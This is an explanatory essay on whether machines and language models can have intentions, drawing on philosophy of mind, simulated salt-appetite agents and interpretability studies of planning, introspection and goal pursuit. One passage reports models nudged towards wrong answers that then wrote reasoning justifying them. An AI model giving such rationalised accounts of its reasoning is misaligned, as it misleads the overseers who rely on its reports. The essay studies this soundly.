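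*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how appealing to function accounts for mistakes. A state in a frog's brain may occur when a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. If the state's function is to detect flies, the frog makes a mistake when it responds to a bee. If the state were instead about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees, and the frog could never be wrong.

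No ancestor of our coffee drinker ever intended to have coffee before a seven o'clock train. Millikan compares new thoughts to the patterns on a chameleon's skin. A pattern may be one that no chameleon has had before, but it still has the function of matching the background, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing matches. Similarly, a new intention can get its function from the inherited mechanisms that form intentions. Someone could use this theory, a form of teleosemantics, to argue that machines cannot have intentions.

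1. A state is about something in its own right only if a history of selection gave it a suitable function.
2. Human brains have such a history, and computers do not.
3. So no state of a computer is about anything in its own right, and a computer has no intentions.

Swampman, the exact copy of Davidson that lightning produces by chance, is a problem for the first premise. Suppose he walks to a shop, finds it closed and goes to another. He seems to intend to buy something, but he has no history. Millikan accepts that such a creature would have no beliefs or intentions. She says she is explaining what these states are in the actual world, much as chemists did for water, and that our reaction to a fantastic coincidence is poor evidence against her account. People who can't accept that Swampman lacks intentions should reject the premise, which means giving up this objection to machines as well.

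The second premise is doubtful even if Millikan is right. Evolution works on a population whose more successful members leave more copies, whereas ordinary training gradually adjusts a single network. But Dretske's theory doesn't require a population. On that theory, a single rat's brain state acquires a function when reward strengthens its link to pressing a lever. A network's internal states also acquire their roles because filling them worked in earlier cases, so it would be arbitrary to count the rat's training and exclude the network's.

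It is less clear what function training gives a network's states. Patrick Butlin argues, as Millière and Buckner report, that learning to predict the next word is the wrong kind of training to give those states the function of tracking the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that developers later train models on people's preferences, which selects states because they help produce factually accurate answers. If they are right, a model's ability to represent the world depends on its history of learning, and a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A critic could object that people reward answers that look accurate to them, so the states' function is only to win approval. This objection is weaker when the reward depends on whether a finished program runs.

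Words can have meaning even when the thing that displays them has no intentions, as with a printed train timetable. Jumbly Grindrod argues that a language model's words have meaning on Millikan's theory of language. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that even if this is right, it does not settle whether the model uses the words intentionally.

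### Having something at stake

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people notice what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and interests. Ruth notices that the coffee tin is empty, but not how many screws hold up the shelf, because she wants coffee. A computer, Dreyfus argued, has only facts, and nothing makes one more important than another. John Haugeland, another American philosopher, wrote more bluntly that computers "don't give a damn".

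Hans Jonas traced concern back to metabolism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A living thing must constantly replace the material it is made of or die, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. A torpedo may steer towards a ship, but only the people who built it care whether it gets there. Evan Thompson developed this idea in *Mind in Life* (2007) with the example of bacteria that swim towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism needs it.

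1. Anyone who intends something acts for the sake of something that matters to her.
2. Things matter only to a being that has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
3. A computer goes on existing whatever it does.
4. So nothing matters to a computer, and it cannot intend anything.

These arguments depend mostly on the claim that only a being whose existence is at stake can care about anything. But a prisoner on hunger strike cares about something more than he cares about staying alive. A defender of the claim can reply that the prisoner could never have come to care about justice if he had not begun life needing milk and warmth. That may be true of how people come to care, but caring might begin differently in something else, as Frankfurt's account would allow.

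Being at risk isn't enough for intention either. A bacterium may starve if it swims the wrong way, but it doesn't settle on a plan and decide how to carry it out. Thompson was describing what he takes to be the simplest kind of mind, not planning. If planning requires more than need, we have to ask whether what it adds could exist without need.

Millière and Buckner describe an account by Butlin on which a machine without a metabolism could be an agent and have desires. For Butlin, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most of these systems don't meet this second standard because their designers specify their goals. This supports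 part of Jonas's point about the torpedo without relying on metabolism.

The claim that a computer goes on existing whatever it does could also stop being true. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots out of soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot could be damaged, and it would have to keep its own condition within safe limits. They suggested that these machines might acquire something like feelings, and with them a source of motivation. This was a design proposal, so it gives no evidence that a robot would have feelings. But someone who accepts the argument from need has reason to see it as a way to build machines with intentions. Jonas might object that the robot still would not make its own body from what it takes in. He would then have to explain why that matters, since a robot that can be destroyed already has something to lose.

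### Programs that run short of salt

Programmers can give a simulated agent a need much more easily than Man and Damasio could. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a framework in which an outcome is rewarding if it brings a bodily variable closer to its ideal level. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) and *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) use this framework to simulate the salt appetite that Berridge and others studied in rats.

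Let H be the amount of sodium in the agent's simulated body and H* the ideal amount. The agent's need, or drive, is D(H) = |H* − H|ᵖ, where p controls how steeply the need rises with distance from H*. If a drink adds K to H, the reward is D(H) − D(H + K). Suppose H* is 50, K is 5 and p is 2.

| Sodium before the drink | Need before | Need after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 475 |
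| 40 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

The same drink is very rewarding to an agent with no sodium, less rewarding to one that needs a little, and punishing to one that has enough. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' model, Duriez and colleagues' model derives the effect of a bodily need from the distance to an ideal level. However, Duriez and colleagues still had to estimate that level by fitting their model to rats' choices.

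Uchida and colleagues started an agent with no sodium and no preference between drinking salt water and doing nothing. After about 20 trials, it almost always drank. After about 80, its sodium had passed the ideal level, so drinking became a punishment and the agent learned to stop. Its sodium then slowly drained, and when it fell below the ideal level at around trial 140, the agent began to drink again.

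Duriez and colleagues found that, like rats, agents short of sodium preferred table salt to potassium chloride but drank lithium chloride as readily as table salt. These results are less impressive than they sound because the researchers had chosen the agents' settings to match the rats' low preference for potassium and had assumed that sodium and lithium taste the same.

In both studies, an agent updates the value of drinking only after it drinks. An agent that had learned to avoid salt would therefore have to try it again before the salt's value rose. Balleine's hungry rats also needed new experience before a value changed, but the rats that jumped on the lever before tasting any salt did not.

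Jonas would say that these agents don't need salt, because the program runs equally well when H is zero. Suppose the programmer now deletes any agent whose sodium reaches zero. The agent has to act to go on existing, but its calculations are the same as before. If it intended nothing before the rule was added, it is hard to see why it would intend something afterwards. A threat can't turn an agent's behaviour into intended action if it changes nothing inside the agent. At a minimum, the agent would have to register the danger and be guided by it.

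The agents also choose one drink at a time from stored values, without deciding in advance to find salt or working out how to get it. A simple learner with an added need therefore has something that resembles appetite, but it does not plan.

### What hormones do and what they are made of

Several hormones help control salt appetite in animals. When the body is short of sodium, angiotensin II rises and stimulates the adrenal glands to release aldosterone. The equations Uchida and colleagues used contain no hormones. A single number represents the body's sodium, and it is enough to make the agent seek salt and then stop. This suggests a dilemma for anyone who says machines cannot have intentions because they lack hormones.

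1. Hormones matter to intention either because of what they do or because of what they are made of.
2. If they matter because of what they do, something else might do it in a machine.
3. If they matter because of what they are made of, someone has to explain why the material matters apart from its effects.
4. Nobody has given a good explanation of that kind.
5. So a machine's lack of hormones is not yet a reason to deny that it could have intentions.

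Medicine gives some support to the second premise. People whose adrenal glands have failed often take fludrocortisone, a synthetic drug that has many of the same effects as the hormone aldosterone although it is a different molecule. But the drug acts on the same receptors in the same kind of living body, so it doesn't show that something without a body could replace a hormone.

The best answer to the dilemma is that nobody can separate what hormones do from the living body they act on. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives similar examples from the brain. One, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons and passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial replacement for the neurons would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Another is that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves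 from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same event can be both a signal and part of keeping the cell alive. Similarly, a part that replaced oxytocin only in the brain, and not in the womb or the breasts, would not have the same role.

These facts make it very hard to copy a brain exactly, but a machine might be able to intend things without being an exact copy. Seth himself mentions programmable chips that a researcher configured with a procedure modelled on evolution. Some of the resulting designs depended on room temperature, and others on where the components were relative to the power supply. Nobody could have relied on these designs to work on another chip, but another chip might still have been able to do the same task.

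The defender therefore has to show that intending, unlike the chips' tasks, requires a tangle of this kind. The hormone studies provide little evidence for this, since even prairie voles without oxytocin receptors formed bonds. But they are a reason to be cautious about simple replacements. A number that makes an agent drink salt water reproduces one effect of a salt shortage but leaves out the illness, the restlessness and any other effects on an animal.

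### Seth on life and consciousness

Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, uses this entanglement to argue that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He calls a creature conscious if it feels like something to be that creature.

1. An ordinary computer could be conscious only if the right computations were enough for consciousness.
2. In a brain, unlike a computer, there is no sharp line between the computations and the material that carries them out.
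3. So we should not assume that computations are enough, and consciousness may well depend on life.

Seth says that this is not a disproof. The usual argument on the other side is to imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behavior would not change, and it would be strange if her experience faded anyway, so it seems that silicon can support consciousness.

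Ned Block objects that the argument from gradually replacing a person's neurons with silicon parts assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on living material, the person's experience would change, and she might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that silicon parts would never behave exactly like neurons, whose activity depends on metabolism, electrical fields and fine details of timing. Both objections weaken the case for conscious computers, but neither shows that consciousness requires life.

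To reach his positive conclusion, Seth has to identify a property of life that consciousness requires and machines cannot have. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Another reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and questions whether anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

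Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks Seth was probably wrong to base so much of it on the theory that brains work by prediction. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth accepts that an artificial system might be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive".

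Seth's argument is not directly about intention. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and he counts goal-directed planning as part of it. He says a system could in principle be intelligent without being conscious. If he is right about life, a computer might still make plans and carry them out with no experience of doing so. To use his argument against machine intentions, we would have to add that only a conscious being can intend anything.

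Searle later defended a similar premise, that a state can be about something in its own right only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. While Ruth is in a dreamless sleep on Sunday night, she still intends to make coffee before her train, so an intention can exist when its owner is feeling nothing. This does not refute Searle, because Ruth can think about her plan when she wakes up.

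Whether his premise is plausible depends on what an intention is. A state could do everything Bratman requires of an intention without involving any experience, but it is less clear that something with no experience could have the non-observational knowledge that Anscombe requires.

### People who lose one source of feeling or movement

If intention required a particular part of the body, people who lost the function of that part should stop having intentions. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem, often from a stroke, leaves a person awake and aware but almost completely paralysed. Many patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had such a stroke in 1995. Although he could barely move, he planned a memoir and kept to that plan for months. He composed passages in his head and dictated them by blinking his left eyelid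 when an assistant reached the right letter of the alphabet. The book, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, was published in 1997.

Other people lose feeling instead of movement. At 19, after an infection, Ian Waterman lost his sense of touch and limb position from the neck down. His muscles still worked, but at first he could not control them. He still had intentions, and they led him to teach himself to sit, stand and walk again by watching his body and thinking about each movement. People born unable to feel pain also want things and make plans.

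These cases show that a person can have intentions without most voluntary movement, without feeling from the limbs, or without pain. They don't show that she could have intentions if she lacked all of these and everything else her body provides. Bauby still had a heartbeat, hormones and a body that needed food, and he had acquired his wants in the ordinary way over more than forty years. The cases count against the claim that a machine lacks intentions merely because it has no limbs or cannot feel pain, but not against Jonas's view, because no one can live without a metabolism and so no case of this kind could test it.

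Laplane's patients, by contrast, could move, and their bodies still needed food and water, but they started almost nothing unprompted. So in people, a living body with needs is not enough to sustain intentions. The brain also has to make some outcomes attractive enough to pursue, and these cases don't show whether only living tissue could do that.

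## Tests for intentions in language models

The arguments about rooms, bodies and metabolism leave open whether a language model has intentions. Researchers can also look inside a model for a state that does what an intention does in a person. For example, Ruth's decision on Sunday to make coffee settled what she would do before she did it, lasted overnight, guided her choice of means and led her to act.

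Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, uses a similar list in the preprint "Intention-like representations in language models?" In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, he explains five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. The table applies them to Ruth.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to make the world fit it, whereas a belief's job is to fit the world | Ruth intends to fill the tin, and believes it is empty |
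| Distality | The state can come long before the action | She decides on Sunday what to do on Monday |
| Abstraction | The state can leave details open | She has not yet chosen a cup |
| Commitment | The state settles a choice between incompatible options, and its owner does not reopen the choice without a reason | She also wants to stay in bed, but gets up |
| Planning | The state leads to decisions about means and rules out conflicting plans | She sets her alarm ten minutes early |

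Williams doubts that the question has a clear yes or no answer, because a state could have some of these properties and lack others. Even the first is hard to establish, because something can cause behaviour without representing a goal, as a puff of air does when it makes someone blink. Ward (2026) argues that a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation when it helps explain how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. The thief's nervous shaking failed a similar test, because it did not adjust to whether his confederate was looking.

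### States that set a task

A language model given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will probably continue with "down", although nobody has told it to give opposites. According to Williams, Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the network that appears when the examples are opposites. They called it a function vector, and found others for translating English into Spanish and for naming a country's capital. When they added the pattern for opposites to a network that was processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare".

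The pattern directs what the model produces, and it is abstract, since it works for many different words. Williams sees two complications. First, a model produces nothing while it reads a prompt, so a pattern active then may only describe the prompt. Second, the network does not write its own text during training on prediction, so training may have selected the pattern for predicting other people's words rather than for directing the model's own. The second complication matters only to those who, like Millikan, think a state's function depends on why it was selected. It also applies less to models that developers later trained by rewarding their output.

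### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found activity that they identified with the word "rabbit". This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance, rather than improvising each word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

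When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, because a comparison with "like" suits a rabbit but not a habit. When they added activity for "green", the model could end the line with that word, although it did not rhyme. The state therefore came before the word it stood for and helped determine the words leading up to it.

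Lindsey and colleagues relied on a few examples from one model. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because Anthropic does not publish the model's internal numbers. Maar and colleagues developed a simpler method and applied it to 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers used ten families of rhyming words, with 105 first lines for each. To try to switch a model from one family to another, they averaged its activity at the end of 85 lines from each family. They subtracted the old family's average from the new family's, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the model's activity at the end of a new line. For example, if one of the numbers that make up this activity averaged 0.2 for the old rhyme and 0.6 for the new one, they would add 1.5 times 0.4, or 0.6, to it. They did this at a single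 position, usually the last word of the first line, and then let the model write the second line without further intervention.

Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering. The main exceptions were two of the models that were worst at rhyming anyway. One model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

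Maar and colleagues tested whether the steering had changed only the last word of the line. They removed that word and the whole first line, then asked the model to complete what was left. It produced a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance would predict, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones, so the middle of the line must have been leading towards the rhyme. The researchers found something similar when models answered questions. Steering a model from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often before it reached the noun.

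In one model, the researchers traced much of the effect to two components that carry information from the first line to later words. Setting only these components to their activity under steering reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect in four couplets. The planning was weaker in small models and stronger in models trained further to follow instructions.

These results count against the idea that a model picks each word without taking later words into account, but they are weaker evidence of intention. A person about to say "elephant" says "an" first, but she has not usually decided on the noun deliberately. This kind of looking ahead is part of speaking fluently. It is closer to what Searle called an intention in action than to Ruth's plan for Monday.

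### Whether the model commits itself

Williams thinks the models do worst on commitment. At the end of the line about the carrot, the states for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were all active, and all of them seemed to influence what came next. If the model wrote the couplet ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times and something else three times. An intention is supposed to settle what one will do, so several states pushing toward different endings look more like desires.

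Keshet goes further and denies that language models have any agency that involves commitment. In Keshet's view, moral responsibility requires such agency, along with original intentionality and the capacity to regard an action as one's own. A model only turns inputs into probabilities in a way it has learned from data.

The random draw that picks each word does not by itself support this conclusion. Random fluctuations may determine when someone reaches for her cup, even though she put it there on purpose. Developers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and the states for "rabbit" and "habit" would both still be active. A complete description in terms of inputs and probabilities does not rule out planning either, since the rhyme experiments found planning in a system that fits this description.

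Williams's point about the competing states is harder to answer. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", very few words other than "rabbit" will fit. One could call this commitment, but it comes from the words already written, whereas Ruth had settled on coffee before she bought anything. A better test would change the half-written line to suit "habit" and see whether the model still found a way to end on "rabbit". If it took the easier rhyme, it would not have been holding to a plan.

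### Words put in a model's mouth

The people in the choice-blindness experiment often defended a choice they had not made. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, describes a similar experiment on a language model. The researchers wrote part of Claude Opus 4.1's reply for it, inserting the word "bread" where it made no sense. In its next reply, the model called the word an accident.

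The researchers then repeated the conversation, but planted activity representing bread in the network before the word appeared. The model now accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier internal state and not only on rereading the conversation.

Another experiment in the study measured how often models notice planted activity. The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. They made the pattern to inject for each concept by recording the network's activity on one text, such as a passage in capital letters, and subtracting its activity on a comparison text. When they injected the pattern at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The commercially released models raised no false alarms in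 100 trials without an injection. If the true false-alarm rate were as high as 3 per cent, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 trials, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

The models still detected only about 20 per cent of injections, and the study calls the ability highly unreliable. That figure doesn't apply to the test with "bread", which was most sensitive to changes in an earlier part of the network and so probably depends on a different mechanism.

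The study describes the model as recalling its prior intentions, but the researchers planted a representation of bread, not of a decision to say "bread". The model may only have checked whether the word fitted what had been active earlier. A woman who had been thinking about lunch might likewise accept that she had meant to say "bread". By the study's own criteria, real introspection also requires a model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state, which the study does not show directly. The study does show that a model's account of its own words can depend on something other than the words. Carruthers thinks that people often explain their habits without access to the internal states behind them.

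What a model writes about its reasons can still be wrong. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers nudged models towards an incorrect answer. The models often wrote reasoning that justified the answer, much as the split-brain patient P.S. explained why he had chosen the shovel. So if a model writes "I intend to check the figures first", that statement is not good evidence of what will determine its next step.

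### Finding a way across a grid

A rhyme is a small goal that a model reaches within a line. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a goal that took many separate actions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model was shown a grid of walls and open squares as text, and had to reach a marked square by choosing one move at a time.

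About 97 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on 7 by 7 grids, compared with about 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Walls also made the task harder. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which would be surprising if the model had only learned particular sequences of moves for particular layouts.

The researchers then added a key. In some grids, the model needed it to open a door. In others the key did nothing.

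| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door in the way | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | |

Fetching a key to open a door is choosing a means to an end. But in the grids without a door, where the key was useless, three-quarters of the model's mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. The difference in success between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance.

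Arghal and colleagues also looked for something like beliefs. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict what each square contained from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. About 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had been as the probe predicted. Perhaps the model was heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were. That possibility would matter to Heyes and Dickinson, because an animal acting on a false belief can look as if it has no goal.

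But a wrong map can also make a wrong move look right by luck, especially on an open grid, where there are usually two equally good moves. Across all moves, the true grid matched the model's behaviour about 87 per cent of the time, and the probe's map 82.5 per cent. If an internal map guided the model, we would expect the probe's map to match better, unless the probe had read the internal map badly. The researchers think it had, because it reduced the model's imprecise representation of the goal's position to a single square.

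Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all correct 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, it was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting five or more. The model seems to start with a faint trace of a plan, which is then replaced by the next step as it prepares to act.

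Researchers can read information from a model's internal state that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues tested for this by changing the activity at the positions in the text where they had read the map. Changing a single layer there had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain other positions. The goal clearly influenced what the model did, but the experiment doesn't show whether the map or the plan they found contributed to that behavior.

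### A devaluation test for a model

The useless key is the closest thing here to outcome devaluation. In the grids without a door, the model's detours to the key resemble a person reaching for the grinder after giving up coffee. But nobody had trained the model to collect that key and then removed the key's value, and the model may have wrongly believed that the key would help. On the grids with two routes, going past the key required no detour, so preferring that route was not a mistake.

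A search found no full devaluation tests on language models, though some may exist. To run one, an experimenter could reward a model for one action that produces gold and another that produces diamonds. She would then make gold worthless in a separate setting and let the model choose between the two actions without giving it either reward. She could also compare the model with an otherwise identical copy that had not learned about the change, which is impossible with rats.

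It is less clear how to make gold worthless to a model. Nausea changes what a rat wants, but the reward in a model's training is only a score that the procedure uses to adjust the network. If the experimenter trains the network further, she may weaken the action itself as well as the wish for gold. If she tells the model that gold now costs money, it may stop because its training text describes many people who would stop.

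Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, think this second problem affects a whole field. In one well-known study, GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score. The models predicted both the direction and the size of the changes, so the study cannot distinguish an anxious model from one that continues a text in the expected way. None of the 43 published studies that Schulz and Scheuber examined had ruled out this second explanation.

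One proposed test compares a trained model with a "told copy", which has not had the training but has read a description of it. If both behave alike, the training has had no effect that reading the description could not produce. Another proposal is to let a state arise from what happens to the model. In a devaluation test, for example, the model would learn that gold was worthless by collecting some and losing points.

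The problem seems less serious for goals than for anxiety. Being anxious involves more than knowing how anxious people answer questions, whereas people acting for a goal normally adjust what they do in response to descriptions. The students who learned that gold had begun to cost them money, for example, learned it from a message on a screen. If a model adjusted its behavior in response to a description of an unfamiliar reward, it would be using information about the outcome rather than repeating a rewarded response. It could still be playing a sensible character from its training text. Schulz and Scheuber also want researchers to test this possibility, either by telling an untrained copy to act the character or by removing the internal feature that carries it.

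### Tasks that take people hours

Some language models can now complete long tasks, so losing track of such tasks is no longer a good reason to say that language models lack intentions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives the same tasks to skilled people and to models. A model's time horizon is how long the people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its current tasks unsuitable for measuring anything longer.

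The 16 hours are how long the tasks take people, so the figure does not mean that the model held one aim for that long. The model also fails half the time on tasks of that length. But a job that takes an expert two working days usually involves unforeseen setbacks. Responses tied to particular cues would rarely be enough to finish it, just as they would not explain how Ruth boiled water in a saucepan when the kettle broke.

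Finishing a long task doesn't show that a model had an intention, since a thermostat can keep a house warm for years without one. A model may also do well by working through a written list of steps, its own or somebody else's. It then has to remember less of the plan itself, though people rely on lists too. More importantly, METR measures whether a model succeeds, not what it would do if success stopped mattering. Suppose an agent is preparing figures for a meeting and finds an email cancelling it. If the agent stops, or asks whether anyone still needs the figures, its work depended on what they were for. If it carries on for hours, it may have been following a routine, or it may have been told to finish whatever happened. Ruth passed a test of this kind when she went back to sleep after the railway cancelled her train.

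### What a goal explains

Daniel Dennett thought we should decide whether something has goals by asking how well goals explain what it does. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its physical parts or, much more easily, from what it was designed to do. A chess program's design is too complicated to follow, so we assume it wants to win, work out what a good player would do, and expect that move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance.

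*Agents and Philosophy* presents the intentional stance as useful for prediction but neutral about what a system is really like, so we can say a thermostat "wants" the room to reach a certain temperature. Dennett's own claim was stronger. He thought a system has beliefs and desires, in the only sense that matters, if treating it as having them lets us predict it reliably and in detail, and if we would otherwise miss a real pattern in its behaviour. The thermostat hardly qualifies, because we learn just as much from a description of its design.

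The main alternative to explaining a language model's behaviour by a goal is that the model repeats patterns from the text it learned from. On the grids, we can predict most of the model's moves by assuming that it wants to reach the marked square, but we can predict some of its detours better by assuming that it does what players in games usually do. Arghal and colleagues mention a measure that builds on Dennett's idea and scores a system by how well a proposed goal predicts its behaviour. Such a measure can show that a goal explains most of what a model does, but someone who follows Searle would say that this shows only that the goal is useful for prediction, and that the model still understands nothing.

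Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, apply a related view to the question of whether models are more like photocopiers. A photocopy means something only because the original did, and even new text from a model could inherit its meaning from the human text the model learned from. But models sometimes make up a new name and use it for a new thing. No human writer had used that name before, so it is hard to explain how the name came to refer to that thing. The explanation would be easier if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.

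According to Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. If a model really answers a question, it is hard to deny that it was trying to tell someone something. But Bender would reject the premise that models answer questions. In her view, they produce text that a reader can use as an answer.

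Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of the mind instead. They argue that language models meet the main conditions for representing the world. One of their examples is a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Using a probe, researchers could determine from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The lists gave only the square where each player placed a disc, but a move in Othello can also turn over discs already on the board, which changes their colour. The network must therefore have computed the current colour of each disc.

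Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about desires and intentions, which also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behavior in games suggests that they plan, but Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence is not decisive. In their view, the answer depends on whether a model's output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. If a model argues for a policy because one user asked it to, and then against it because another user did, it does not seem to want either outcome.

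That may be a reason to deny that the model has lasting desires of its own, but it is a weaker reason to deny that it intends anything. A waiter who brings one customer coffee and another tea does both on purpose, though he may not care what anyone drinks. Laplane's patient seemed to start nothing by himself, yet he mowed the lawn intentionally when his son told him to. A model could take up an aim from an instruction and keep to it until the task was over. The waiter does have his own reason to do what customers ask, such as his wages. A model trained to be helpful may have nothing equivalent, or its training may have given it a general disposition to help that serves the same purpose.

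In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) warn against settling such questions by looking only inside the network. They describe a common method, close to Williams's, in which a researcher lists what beliefs, desires and intentions each do, then calls an internal state an intention if it does what intentions do and not what the others do. They argue that such findings mean little without evidence from behaviour. The state for "rabbit" looked like a plan because suppressing it changed the whole line, whereas the map in the grid experiment was easy to read but did not clearly change what the model did. A researcher who found a state in an agent that seemed to stand for finishing the figures before the meeting would still have to cancel the meeting and see what the agent did next.
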